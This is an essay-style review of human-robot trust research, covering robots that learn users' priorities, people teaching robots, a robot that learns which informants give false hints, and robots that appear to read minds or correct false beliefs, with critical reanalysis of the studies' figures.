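Yuan and colleagues suggest that explanations mattered less because the scouts always reached their destination and were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake. This is plausible. Participants had good reason to trust all the scouts equally if they took the questions to be about arriving safely, but their trust was poorly calibrated if they were thinking of the commander's priorities, because the scouts in the proposals-only group were worse at following them. Each participant met only one set of scouts, so they had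 no others to compare them with.

A simulation by Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, gives this account some support. A robot advised simulated people on whether to take precautions before entering buildings that might contain a threat. They trusted the robot even if its priorities differed from theirs when threats were rare, but the same mismatch reduced their trust when threats were common. However, the researchers programmed these people to gain trust when the robot's advice turned out at least as well as the alternative, and to lose it otherwise. The results depend on that assumption and don't show whether real people behave this way.

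The scout experiment could not test the explanation either, because the scouts were equally safe in all three groups. A new experiment could let the scouts fail in some games and compare the effect of explanations with and without that risk. It could also check whether each person's trust rose and fell with their scouts' accuracy. Clear explanations might raise trust in scouts that have learned the right priorities and lower it in scouts that have not, and a group average could hide both effects.

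### When adapting to a person raises trust

Yuan and colleagues varied the explanations, but the scouts learned from feedback in every group, so their result leaves open whether people would trust scouts more if they adapted. Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested this with real people in a similar search task. A soldier in a simulated town had to search 40 sites for gunmen. At each site, a robot recommended whether to send in an armoured vehicle first, and the participant decided. Using the vehicle took about 15 seconds, while meeting a gunman without it reduced the soldier's health. Participants chose how to balance health against time, whereas the commanders in the scout game were given their priorities.

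The robot estimated this balance from participants' choices, but its learning rule took account of something that the scouts' rule left out. A person may accept advice because they trust the adviser, not because the advice fits their priorities. If *t* is their level of trust, from 0 to 1, and *q* is the probability that they would choose the recommended action by themselves, the rule gives

*P*(accept) = *t* + (1 − *t*)*q*

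Suppose *q* is 0.9 if the person cares most about health and 0.1 if they care most about time. Without any trust, acceptance is nine times as likely from the first person as from the second. With trust at 0.8, the probabilities of acceptance are 0.98 and 0.82, so an acceptance is almost no evidence of which person it came from. A rejection is still nine times as likely from the second person, however high their trust. By the same reasoning, scouts would find it harder to learn the priorities of a commander who trusted them enough to approve most of their routes. They would also misread these approvals as evidence of the commander's priorities.

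Bhat and Shi had each participant work with three robots. The first assumed that the participant shared its priorities. The second learned the participant's priorities and used them to predict the participant's behaviour, but still based its advice on its own priorities. The third learned the participant's priorities and adopted them. In the first experiment, with 30 people, the robots started with a good estimate of participants' priorities based on data from similar participants. In the second, with 24 people, they had no such information.

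| Measure | Did not learn | Learned but did not adapt | Learned and adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1), good starting estimate | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Average trust, no starting information | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed (of 40), good starting estimate | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Recommendations followed, no starting information | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |

Adapting raised trust only in the second experiment, where the robot had a mismatch to correct. Learning made little difference unless the robot also changed its advice. In the first experiment, participants said they would be less willing to rely on the adaptive robot than on the one that did not learn. Bhat and Shi suggest that its small adjustments may have made it seem less predictable.

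The extra trust in the second experiment was less clearly justified. The team's score, weighted by each participant's own priorities, did not differ significantly among the three robots. Bhat and colleagues note that participants usually had enough information to decide for themselves and acted much the same whichever robot advised them. Participants may have trusted the adaptive robot largely because it recommended what they were going to do anyway. If so, they followed more of its recommendations out of agreement rather than reliance for the most part, and such a robot could also recommend the same mistakes a person was already going to make.

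Shared priorities did not guarantee trust either. In the simulation by Bhat and colleagues, an extremely cautious robot lost the trust of an equally cautious person, especially when threats were rare. The robot's advice was sensible given the risk, but the person judged it by what happened, and most precautions turned out to be unnecessary. Bhat and colleagues suggest that a robot might do better by only partly adopting such a person's priorities.

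## Trust between teacher and learner

People who teach a robot see its early mistakes and can tell whether it makes fewer over time, so their trust might match its ability more closely than other users' trust does. The robot also has to decide how far to rely on the teacher, who may be mistaken, clumsy or dishonest. Researchers have mostly studied the teacher's trust in the robot and the robot's trust in the teacher separately.

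### Fifteen lessons in good behaviour

Chi and Malle, at Brown University, study how people teach a simulated robot to behave in a healthcare setting. In each trial, the teacher can either tell the robot what to do or evaluate the action it proposes. *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023) found that 89.5% of teachers used both methods, and that they adapted to the difficulty of the task, the robot's latest action and its progress so far. Chi and Malle also report, in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* (2023), that teachers' choice of method depended on how much they had come to trust the robot.

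*People Dynamically Update Trust When Interactively Teaching Robots* (2023) tracked the trust of 220 people over 15 trials as they taught a robot. Their momentary feelings of trust rose and fell with the robot's last result, the difficulty of the current task and how much the robot had learned overall. Their broader judgement of its trustworthiness grew steadily, especially if it learned fast. Their willingness to rely on it for new tasks increased only if it was a faster learner.

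These results suggest that teachers notice evidence of competence. In *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, Chi and Malle (2024) tested whether teaching itself also affects trust. They randomly assigned people to teach the robot interactively or only to supervise it. In both groups, the robot made many mistakes at first and almost none by the end. Teachers lost less trust during the early mistakes than supervisors did, and they ended up trusting the robot more on additional tasks. They also took more credit for its improvement, even when it learned slowly.

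That credit was probably undeserved, because the experimenters controlled the robot's progress. As with the higher ratings in the medicine-bottle experiment, it is unclear whether the teachers' extra trust was justified. If teachers and supervisors saw the robot perform equally well, the teachers' trust was better calibrated only if the supervisors trusted the robot too little.

A later study by the same researchers, *Teaching methods shape expectations, but performance determines human trust in robot learners*, gives more weight to performance. Brown University lists it among its 2025 publications.

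### Tasks that nobody taught

Whether a teacher should trust a robot with a new task depends on how the robot learned the old ones. As long as Ana's drying rack stayed in one place, a robot that copied her movements could succeed just as often as one that had inferred her goal, so she could not tell from teaching it which kind she had.

When people decide whether to hand a robot a task, they seem to consider its capability and intention as well as their overall trust in it. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2020) asked participants in an online survey whether they would hand control to a simulated drone in different tasks. Estimates of the drone's capability and intention both correlated strongly with overall trust, but overall trust was not enough to predict the decision, which also depended on the two separate estimates. A teacher who has watched a robot improve at one task knows something about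 its capability there, but perhaps less about its capability or intention in other tasks.

Taking part in a system's training can even lower trust. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, simulated a system that detected objects in images. Participants who gave it feedback trusted it less and thought it less accurate than those who did not, whether or not its accuracy improved. These results may differ from Chi and Malle's because correcting a detector makes people look for its errors, whereas the healthcare robot's improvement was obvious. Hou and Broekens (2025) make a related criticism of research on how people judge a learning agent. They argue that when participants teach while they watch, researchers cannot easily separate what the participants observed from what they expected.

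Tarakli (2026) varied how deeply people were involved in teaching a robot. People who were more involved felt more invested, but whether they viewed the robot positively depended strongly on its transparency and behaviour. In *Human or Agent*, Bliek, Cansev and Beckerle (2026) studied agents trained on human data and found that trust did not always match ratings of performance. Trust also depended on how human-like the behaviour seemed. A robot that learns by copying people could therefore gain trust from how it moves as well as from its results.

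Watching a robot learn seems to help people match their trust to its performance on tasks they have seen. The evidence is weaker for tasks it hasn't been taught, because Chi and Malle measured people's trust and intentions, not whether they gave the robot the tasks it would get right and kept the rest.

### What failure does to the teacher

In *The Effects of a Robot's Performance on Human Teachers for Learning from Demonstration Tasks* (2021), Hedlund, Johnson and Gombolay had participants teach a robot three tasks. Participants guided its arm by hand, steered it remotely or demonstrated the movement while cameras tracked them. The experimenters had programmed the robot to succeed or fail, so its success did not depend on how well participants taught it.

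When the robot failed, participants trusted it less. They also trusted themselves less, thought worse of their own teaching and expected other people to trust them less. In a further analysis, their trust in themselves was closely linked to what they believed others, including the robot, thought of them. Participants blamed themselves for a failure they had not caused, much as the teachers in Chi and Malle's study took credit for progress that the experimenters controlled.

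Failure can also prompt people to teach more carefully. *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024) found that people spent more time teaching a robot and gave it more detailed feedback when it made errors. When they had to choose one method, they tended to correct the action after an error and to give a simple verdict after a success. A robot could therefore treat a switch from verdicts to corrections as evidence that the teacher thinks something has gone wrong.

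The absence of a correction is harder to interpret. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people supervise a robot that picked up and placed objects. Participants often held back necessary corrections when the robot was incompetent, and were more likely to make unnecessary ones when it was highly competent. Many learning methods assume that people intervene when the robot departs from what they want and leave it alone otherwise. If the robot is incompetent, such a method would tend to count it as approval when a discouraged teacher doesn't correct a mistake.

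The robot can reduce some of this confusion by showing what it has and has not learned. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes studies in which this helped people concentrate on the parts of a task where the robot was still uncertain. It suggests, more tentatively, that such openness may also promote trust. In *How Can Everyday Users Efficiently Teach Robots by Demonstration?*, Sakr, Zhang and colleagues propose using a measure of the robot's uncertainty to guide people towards more useful demonstrations.

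### A robot that learns whose hints to follow

All of these methods leave the robot dependent on its teacher. In *Would a robot trust you?*, Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues (2019) gave a robot a way to estimate whether a person is a reliable source of information. Here "trust" means only that the robot's software predicts that a person's hints will be right and acts on them.

Pepper, a humanoid robot, sits across a table from an informant. The informant puts a sticker in one of two marked places and tells the robot where to look. Some informants are helpers, who always tell the truth, and others are trickers, who always point to the wrong place. For the first six rounds, the robot follows every hint, checks whether the sticker is there and stores the episode. After that, it decides whether to follow the hint or look in the other place.

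The software builds a separate Bayesian network for each informant, whom it recognises by face. A Bayesian network is a set of variables in which each one's probabilities depend on the variables that feed into it. This network has four:

- *X*ᴵ, where the informant believes the sticker is
- *Y*ᴵ, where the informant says it is, which depends on *X*ᴵ
- *X*ᴿ, where the robot believes it is
- *Y*ᴿ, where the robot looks, which depends on both *X*ᴿ and *Y*ᴵ

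Suppose a helper has given six true hints, three for each side, and now points left. The robot cannot see the sticker, so the network gives each value of *X*ᴿ a probability of one half. For the case where *X*ᴿ is "left" and the hint is "left", it has three stored episodes, and in all of them left was the place to look. For the case where *X*ᴿ is "right" and the hint is "left", it has none. Vinanzi and colleagues describe the probabilities as simple proportions of past episodes, but the values they report fit a count that starts at one for each outcome:

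*P*(*Y*ᴿ = left) = ½ × (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) + ½ × (0 + 1)/(0 + 2) = ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.65

The robot looks left. With a tricker, the three "left" hints all came when the sticker was on the right. The same sum is then ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.35, so the robot looks right.

If the helper then lies for the first time, pointing left when the sticker is on the right, the case that had no episodes now has one, and its term falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The next time the helper points left, the probability that the robot looks left is ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.33, about 0.57. Three more lies of the same kind lower it to 0.53, 0.50 and 0.48, so the robot stops following these hints once the lies outnumber the truths.

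The figure of 0.65 is good enough for choosing between two places, but it is not the chance that the hint is right. Even after thousands of true hints, it could not rise above 0.75, because the case with no episodes always contributes a half. A robot that had to weigh a hint against the consequences of a mistake would need a better estimate.

### Expectations about strangers

When the robot meets someone new, it has no episodes to count, so it borrows some from its memories of other people. The software gives each memory an importance,

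*v* = |*I* − *H*| / (Δ*t* + 1)

*I* is the surprise of the episode in bits, *H* is the average surprise of all episodes with that person, and Δ*t* is the time since the episode happened. The software discards memories of very low importance and makes two or three copies of the most important ones. It then samples five memories and adds a mirror image of each, so that the newcomer's network is not biased towards left or right.

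If an informant told the truth nine times in ten, a lie carries 3.32 bits of surprise and a true hint carries 0.15, compared with an average of 0.47. Five steps later, the lie has an importance of 0.48 and the robot keeps two copies of it, while a true hint of the same age has an importance of 0.05 and the robot keeps one. After about a hundred steps, the robot still has the lie but has dropped the true hint. This imitates a human tendency to remember betrayals, but it may also make a robot that has met mostly honest people expect too many lies from the next person.

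Vinanzi and colleagues tested the memory in simulation, with groups of eight informants that ranged from all helpers to all trickers. Robots that had met more helpers tended to trust a stranger, and those that had met more trickers tended not to.

### The comparison with children

The sticker game comes from an experiment by Vanderbilt and colleagues with 90 children, 30 each aged three, four and five. The children watched a video of an adult giving another adult either good advice (a helper) or bad advice (a tricker) about where a sticker was. The same adviser then gave them a hint. Only the five-year-olds told the helpers apart from the trickers.

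Vinanzi and colleagues gave their robot two settings. With the "mature" setting, it followed the helper's hints but looked in the opposite place from the one the tricker named. With the "immature" setting, it followed both, giving each one's hint a value of 0.65.

The results show that the network can represent both patterns of behaviour, but not that it develops as children do. In the immature setting, the software records that the tricker believed what the hint said, which makes the tricker's record look like a helper's. The programmers thus built in the failure they wanted to reproduce, and the model does not explain how a child gets from one stage to the next. The tasks also differed, because the robot learned from six rounds in which it checked each hint itself, whereas the children had to learn from watching someone else.

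### Taking over from an unreliable partner

Hints about a sticker are an unusually simple kind of teaching. In *The collaborative mind*, Vinanzi, Cangelosi and Goerick (2021) combined the trust network with software that infers a partner's intentions during a joint task. Four coloured blocks lie on a table, two on each side. The partners must put them in a line, taking blocks alternately from the left and right, which allows eight valid lines.

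A person demonstrates each line once. The robot groups similar combinations of body posture and head direction, and stores each demonstration as a sequence of these groups. When a new partner starts to build, another Bayesian network compares their movements with the stored sequences. As soon as one line's probability exceeds 0.5, the robot treats it as the partner's goal.

If the robot trusts its partner, it hands over the remaining blocks and judges the finished line. Otherwise, it first checks the blocks already on the table. If they break the rule, the robot corrects them and finishes the line itself. If they are valid, it helps as usual, which gives the partner a chance to regain the robot's trust.

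A COVID-19 lockdown kept the researchers out of their laboratory, so they tested the system on seven simulated partners in runs of 100 rounds. The table shows the share of rounds that ended in a valid line, with and without the trust network.

| Simulated partner | Without trust network | With trust network |
|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 0% | 97% |
| Succeeds 50 times, then fails 50 times | 50% | 50% |
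| Fails 50 times, then succeeds 50 times | 50% | 97% |
| Succeeds at random half the time | 50% | 66% |
| Succeeds at random 80% of the time | 80% | 80% |
| Succeeds at random 20% of the time | 20% | 95% |
| Succeeds 80% of the time, distrusted at first | 80% | 81% |

The average gain was about a third, most of it with partners who usually failed. The last row also suggests that an unfair first impression fades, since the robot soon had enough experience with the partner to override it.

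The robot missed fifty failures in a row with the partner who failed only in the second half. It started with four successful episodes in memory and added fifty more in the first half, so the failures never outnumbered the successes. The network gives old and recent episodes equal weight. If the robot had counted only the ten most recent rounds, six failures would have changed its judgment.

The results with the opposite partner show a problem with the measure. The robot kept distrusting this partner until almost the end of a long run of perfect work, yet it still scored 97% because the simulation has no penalty for checking a competent person's work. By this measure, a robot that never trusted anyone would probably score highest. A real partner might resent the supervision or stop trying, which the experiment could not measure.

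### Mistaken, unskilled or deceptive

The 2021 system treats deliberate and accidental failures alike. This is reasonable when the robot already knows the rule and can repair the line whatever went wrong. A robot that is still learning the task can't check a demonstration against a known rule, so what it should do with a bad one depends on why it was bad.

Vinanzi and colleagues suggested in 2019 that their network could tell a trick from an honest error because it has a separate variable for what the informant believes. Their own results show how delicate this distinction is. When the sticker is on the left and the robot predicts a tricker's behaviour, their table gives a 57% chance that the tricker believes "left" and a 62% chance that the tricker says "right", which fits a lie. They write in the text that the tricker probably believes "right" as well, which would make it an honest mistake,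 but the network's arithmetic matches the table.

The network's answer also depends on an assumption, because its mature setting treats every wrong hint as coming from someone who knows the truth. This was correct in the experiment, where the informants had placed the sticker themselves, so the robot never had to recognise an honest mistake. An informant who sat opposite the robot and said "left" to mean their own left would be wrong every time and would look exactly like a tricker. Someone who was guessing would be easier to rule out, because they would have only a 1 in 64 chance of being wrong six times in a row.

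A mistaken teacher's demonstration is still good evidence of her goal, provided the robot allows for the mistake. The belief-tracking robot did this when Ana reached for the wrong jar, and it has no reason to discount her other demonstrations.

If she knows where the sugar is but spills half of it, her goal is clear, but copying her movements would be a poor idea. In the formula for noisily rational choice, her β is low. More demonstrations should help, since clumsy errors tend to go in different directions. *Teaching Robots using Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) develops methods that account for how well people demonstrate and how much effort they are willing to make. If several people are available, the robot could also learn from the best of them. *Enhancing Social Learning in Humanoid Robots Taught by Non-Expert Human Teachers* includes work on how robots can identify suitable teachers.

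More demonstrations from a deceptive teacher can make a robot's inferences worse, because the errors all push it toward the conclusion the teacher wants. In the sticker game, a consistent liar is as useful as a helper only because there are two places, so the robot can look in the other one. With ten places, a lie rules out one and leaves nine equally likely. A tricker who notices that the robot reverses every hint can also start telling the truth. A robot that assumes it is being taught, as the scouts did, is especially vulnerable because it infers more from every answer.

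The robot could try to tell these cases apart by checking whether the person was able to see the sticker, or by pointing out an error and seeing whether it recurs. A mistaken person will usually stop making the error, while an unskilled one may need practice and a deceptive one may not want to stop. Until it knows, the robot might do better to ask for another demonstration than to announce a judgment. The block-building robot was designed to tell partners openly when it did not trust them. If Hedlund and colleagues are right that teachers' confidence depends on what they think the robot thinks of them, this message could discourage an honest beginner who only needed more practice.

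## The book-guessing game: robots that appear to read minds

The robot in the sticker game had to work out which people were lying to it. People who see a robot catch a liar might trust it more, even if it sometimes makes mistakes. Rossi, Andriella and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Effect of Theory of Mind on People's Trust*, tested this on visitors to a fantasy festival in Barcelona. Their robot had no lie-detection software. A hidden experimenter operated it from a script, a setup known as a Wizard of Oz study.

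### Catching a liar

Each of the 123 participants sat opposite TIAGo, a robot that could speak and move its head. A second player, secretly an actor, sat beside them. In the first round, the robot had to guess when a book was published. The participant and the actor both knew the date and each gave the robot a hint, but the actor always gave a wrong date. The robot either told the actor that it believed the wrong answer was deliberate or did not notice the lie. It then guessed either the right date or a wrong one.

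In the second round, the robot chatted with both players about books and made no errors, which gave it a chance to regain any trust it had lost. In the third, the participant had to choose between two dates for another book. Whichever they chose, the robot told them their answer was wrong and that they could change it.

Participants then rated the robot's reliability on a seven-point scale, along with their faith that it would perform correctly in new situations.

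| What the robot did in the first round | Participants | Reliability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught the lie, gave the right date | 31 | 4.88 | 4.89 |
| Caught the lie, gave a wrong date | 35 | 3.75 | 3.89 |
| Missed the lie, gave the right date | 28 | 4.50 | 3.88 |
| Missed the lie, gave a wrong date | 29 | 2.59 | 3.07 |

Catching the lie and giving the right date each raised both ratings significantly. Giving the right date raised the reliability rating by 1.52 points, about twice as much as catching the lie (0.77). Each raised the faith rating by about 0.9 points.

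In Rossi and colleagues' study, people rated the robot that missed the lie and made no errors more reliable on average (4.50) than the one that caught the lie but gave a wrong date (3.75). Rossi and colleagues write the opposite in their conclusion. The two robots scored the same on faith.

The researchers had also expected that a robot with an apparent theory of mind would lose less trust when it made a mistake. A wrong date lowered the robot's reliability rating by 1.13 points if it had caught the lie and by 1.91 if it had missed it, but this difference was not significant. Faith ratings fell slightly more for the robot that had caught the lie (0.99 against 0.82). The experiment therefore supports the simpler claim that people rated the robot more highly if it caught the lie, whether or not it got the date right.

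### Who changed their answer

When the robot told participants that they were wrong, 75.6% of them changed their answer. Their decisions did not differ significantly between the four versions of the robot, so the higher ratings did not come with a detectable difference in reliance. Most participants had little or no experience with robots, and Rossi and colleagues suggest that people may have been enjoying the novelty and had little reason to worry about a wrong answer.

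Some participants changed a correct answer, but it is unclear how many. The paper states that 30% of participants guessed the date correctly, and later that 30% changed their answer even though they had guessed correctly. The second figure could be a percentage of any one of three groups.

If the first figure means that 37 of the 123 participants were right before the robot spoke, then the robot gave wrong advice to those 37 and right advice to the other 86, since there were only two dates to choose from. In total, 93 people followed its advice.

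| The second 30% is a share of | Wrong advice followed (of 37) | Right advice followed (of 86) |
|---|---|---|
| Those who were right at first | 11 (30%) | 82 (95%) |
| Those who changed their answer | 28 (76%) | 65 (76%) |
| All participants | 37 (100%) | 56 (65%) |

In the first case, people were good at telling when to follow the robot. In the second, they could not tell at all, and in the third, they were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. The paper's wording fits the third case best, but it would be strange if everyone who was right followed the robot while a third of those who were wrong did not. The published figures are therefore not enough to determine whether participants' reliance was well calibrated.

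Always obeying the robot would have produced the right date 70% of the time, but only because most people's first guess was wrong. The robot gave everyone the same advice, so the advice did not indicate whether a particular answer was correct. In informal interviews, people who had guessed correctly said they felt deceived and resented the robot. They had given their ratings after the robot revealed the right date, so this resentment may have affected the scores.

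### Reading a mind or knowing a date

People may trust a robot that catches a lie simply because catching one is difficult. *The Role of Robot Competence, Autonomy, and Personality on Trust Formation* (2025) found that a robot's competence was a key influence on what people thought and felt about it and whether they delegated tasks to it.

In the book game, the robot could know that the hint was false from the date alone, without understanding the actor. After the game, 30% of participants thought the robot had known the answer all along, and another 22% were unsure. These participants may have taken its remark to the actor as evidence of a good memory. About a quarter of participants thought someone was controlling the robot, so some may have been rating that person's insight.

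The display of mind-reading was not very convincing either. Across all four versions, 41% of participants said the robot had detected the lie, 29% said it had not, and 30% did not know. People who saw the robot catch the lie were significantly less likely to say it had missed the lie, but not significantly more likely to say it had noticed. Comparing the ratings of participants who thought the robot had noticed with the ratings of those who did not would show more directly whether trust followed from this belief.

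Researchers could also separate the effect of apparent mind-reading from that of competence by having the robot catch a different kind of error, such as a misprint on the participant's card. Spotting a misprint requires knowledge of books but no insight into anyone's intentions. If this raised faith in the robot as much as catching the lie did, the apparent theory of mind would have added nothing.

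The extra faith was also probably undeserved. All four versions were the same machine with the same kind of script, and none would have handled a new situation better than the others. Participants could not know this, and it was reasonable to give the robot some credit for noticing the lie. But one version caught the lie and still gave a wrong date, so noticing the lie had not helped it find the answer. If people concluded from its apparent insight that it would be better at other tasks, they were overtrusting it.

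### Prices, coins and a maze

An earlier experiment found almost the reverse pattern, a difference in behaviour but none in stated trust. Mou, Ruocco and colleagues (2021), in *When Would You Trust a Robot?*, first showed participants a video of the robot Pepper taking a version of the Sally-Anne test. In one video, Pepper correctly said that a woman would look for a cube under the cup where she had left it. In the other, Pepper said she would look under the cup where a man had put the cube while she was away.

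Participants then played a price game with Pepper. The robot described a household object and offered two prices, and the participant chose one. For eight of the 16 objects, the robot disagreed with the choice, whatever it was, and asked whether the participant wanted to change it.

The 29 people in the analysis changed their choice 45% of the time if they had seen the robot pass the test and 31% of the time if they had seen it fail, a difference of about one object in eight. The reported p-value of 0.047 matches a one-tailed test, which tests for a difference only in the expected direction. Mou and colleagues had planned their sample size assuming a two-tailed test, which would give a p-value of about 0.095, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

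Their trust questionnaire showed no difference between the groups, although people who saw the robot pass rated it as slightly more credible, more human-like and safer. Mou and colleagues suggest that questionnaires can miss attitudes people are unaware of. This may be true, but it cannot explain the festival results, where a difference appeared in the questionnaires but not in behaviour.

The competence objection applies here too. One group had just watched the robot get a simple question wrong, which may have made them doubt its prices. A robot that failed at arithmetic might have lost as much influence. Pepper's disagreements also did not depend on which price was correct, so changing answers more often was not a sign of better judgement.

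*Robot, Did You Read My Mind?* (Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment by several of the same researchers, which used coins instead of prices. Participants watched a robot take the Sally-Anne test and then invested coins in it over several rounds. On average, they invested more in the robot that showed a higher level of theory of mind, but trust did not differ significantly across the rounds.

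*Exploring Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Romeo, McKenna and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to testing whether people's trust was well placed. Participants worked online with a robot to find a way through a maze. One version of the robot was neutral, another explained its reasoning in technical terms, and a third imitated theory of mind. Romeo and colleagues conclude that the third version affected people's decisions and made their trust better match the robot's abilities.

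The technical version is a useful comparison because it could also make the robot seem competent. If calibration improved only with the version that talked about people's thoughts, apparent competence is less likely to explain the improvement. The imitation still depended on human control.

In *Enhancing Robot Assistive Behaviour with Reinforcement Learning and Theory of Mind*, Andriella, Falcone and Rossi (2024) raise this limitation about the festival, price and maze studies. They built a robot that chose its own hints in a game of matching pairs of cards. It used simple rules to estimate from a player's earlier moves which card they were looking for, then referred to those moves to explain its hint. In a test with 56 visitors to a fair, people who played with this robot did better and accepted its help more often than people whose robot lacked these abilities. The hints, the explanations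 and the impression of being understood could each have contributed. In *Can You Handle The Truth?*, Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested in person whether people trust a robot more if it corrects their mistaken beliefs.

### A robot that notices the toys have moved

Angelopoulos and colleagues tried to separate understanding what a person wants from understanding what they believe, two parts of theory of mind. In their online study, 110 participants asked a simulated robot to tidy away a ball and a teddy bear. Participants saw where the toys were, then fog covered the room and the toys swapped places. Participants chose which location the robot should go to first. Each participant interacted with one of four versions of the robot.

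| What the robot took into account | What it did |
|---|---|
| Wishes and beliefs | Said that someone had moved the toys, and asked whether to take this one or try the other place |
| Beliefs only | Said that someone had moved the toys, and took the one it had found |
| Wishes only | Went where the participant had told it to, and said it was taking the object they had suggested |
| Neither | Went to a place the participant had not chosen, and said it was picking up the object |

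The first version used a model based on the same principles as the food-truck model, and a separate learning method that broke the job into collecting and delivering each toy. Suppose a person wants the ball and sends the robot to a place where it finds the teddy bear. If the person hears about the swap and redirects the robot, the model infers that they now know where the ball is. If they tell the robot to take the toy anyway, the model infers that they still think the toy is the ball. The robot's spoken explanations were scripted.

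Participants gave the first version the highest scores for theory of mind and for transparency, meaning how well they could understand and predict its behaviour. On both measures, it scored significantly higher than the last two versions, but not significantly higher than the version that considered only beliefs. Participants who credited the robot with more theory of mind also tended to find it more transparent, with a correlation of 0.61.

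Angelopoulos and colleagues had predicted that people would trust the most transparent robot most, but the version that considered only beliefs received the highest trust scores. The only significant differences were between this version and the one that considered neither beliefs nor wishes, with p-values of 0.014 for trust in the robot's performance and 0.006 for moral trust. Only the difference in moral trust would remain significant after a strict correction for comparing six pairs of versions.

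The researchers do not know why the first version did not score higher. It may have been chance, or people may have liked a robot that did the job without asking them a question. The two higher-scoring versions both told people about the swap. A robot could do this by comparing the room with an earlier picture of it, without modelling anyone's beliefs. The "wishes only" robot announced that it was taking the suggested object when the object was not the one the person expected. People may have been responding to useful and accurate information, which is a good reason to trust a robot but not evidence that they value mind-reading itself.

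Other researchers can easily omit these qualifications when they cite the work. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) cites Angelopoulos and colleagues for the claim that people consider robots that reason about human beliefs more trustworthy. One comparison in their study supports this claim, but the prediction about trust failed.

### A car with a name and a voice

A machine can also seem to have a mind without showing any sign that it understands people. In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) had participants use a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some used an automated car that controlled its own steering and speed, and some used a comparable automated car called Iris, which had a female gender and a woman's voice.

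People trusted Iris to drive more competently than the automated car without these features. They were also more relaxed during a simulated crash that another driver caused, and they blamed the car less for it. This evidence goes beyond questionnaires, but staying calm in a crash differs from deciding when to take over the wheel.

Unlike the festival robot, which showed an extra skill when it caught the lie, Iris had no extra driving skill. The competence objection is therefore weaker here, and the experiment is better evidence that human-like features alone can raise trust. The calibration problem is also clearer. The two automated cars had comparable abilities, so a name and a voice were no good reason to expect better driving.

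Andriella and colleagues describe a later online study by Barchard and others in which people who credited a robot with more theory of mind were also more willing to use it. This correlation does not show which came first. People who already like robots may be more likely both to use them and to see minds in them.

The results from the tidying robot suggest a looser link with trust, since the version that people credited with the most theory of mind was not the one they trusted most. Human-like behaviour can also count against a robot that makes mistakes. In an experiment reported by Robohub, Pepper's errors made people more suspicious, especially when the robot was expressive. People may expect more of a robot that seems to understand a conversation, so its mistakes may look less like ordinary malfunctions.

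## The coloured-ball task: a robot that corrects a false belief

In the sugar and salt example, the kitchen robot had good reason to tell Ana that the sugar was in the white jar, but this would have helped only if she believed it. In *Can You Handle The Truth?*, Hellou and colleagues tested whether people accept this kind of correction and whether they trust a robot more for offering it. Their robot, a Pepper, used a model of what the participant believed to choose its own responses, unlike the festival robot.

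Each participant drew one of six papers, which gave an order for three coloured balls. The robot, Pepper, had to work out this order from the participant's requests. The participant saw which ball went into which of three boxes, then left the room to fill in a questionnaire while the experimenter swapped two of the balls. The participant then came back and asked for the balls one at a time. Pepper tried to correct the false belief for 50 participants and went along with it for 48.

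### Seven variables and one trial

Pepper's software was a Bayesian network, like the one in the sticker game, with seven variables.

| Variable | What it represents | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| World | Where the balls really are | Six arrangements |
| Human belief | Where the participant thinks they are | Six arrangements |
| Object asked | The ball the participant requests | Red, green, blue |
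| Robot feedback | The robot's last gesture | Left, middle, right, none |
| Robot action | What the robot does next | Point left, middle or right, or correct the belief |
| Human feedback | The participant's answer | Yes, no |
| Updated belief | What the participant thinks afterwards | Six arrangements |

The first four variables determine the robot's action. They can combine in 6 × 6 × 3 × 4 = 432 ways, and for each combination the network assigns a probability to each of the four possible actions. Hellou and colleagues set these probabilities using simulated examples of every situation possible in the experiment. The examples already contained the right response, so the network did not learn on its own that correcting people is useful.

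The robot also had an easier task than the food-truck model, which infers goals and beliefs together. Every participant had seen the original arrangement and missed the swap, so the robot could start with a correct estimate of their beliefs.

Suppose the boxes held red, green and blue from left to right, and the experimenter swapped red and green. The participant's paper lists green, blue, red.

1. The participant asks for green, which they believe is in the middle.
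2. Pepper points to the left box, where the green ball now is.
3. The participant objects.
4. The correcting robot explains that the ball is no longer where they think it is. The compliant robot skips this step.
5. If the participant accepts the correction, the network updates its estimate of their belief and Pepper records green. Otherwise Pepper follows their instruction and records red, the ball that is really in the middle.
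6. The participant asks for blue, which has not moved.
7. The participant asks for red. Pepper ends with green, blue, red if they accepted the correction, and with red, blue, green if they did not.

The "robot feedback" variable distinguishes step 4 from step 2. The world, the request and the participant's belief are the same at both steps, but by step 4 Pepper has already made a gesture, so the network can have Pepper correct the belief instead of pointing again.

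On this account, the compliant robot also began by pointing to the right box, and the two robots differed only in the explanation in step 4. That is a small difference from which to judge a robot's mind or character.

### No detectable gain in trust

After Pepper announced the order it had worked out, participants rated it on eight measures. Three covered its apparent theory of mind: whether it had considered their initial belief, helped them understand the change and followed their instructions. The other five were warmth, competence, discomfort, trust in its performance and moral trust. Ratings of the two robots did not differ significantly on any of the eight measures (p-values from 0.19 to 1.0), and the compliant robot even scored slightly higher for competence.

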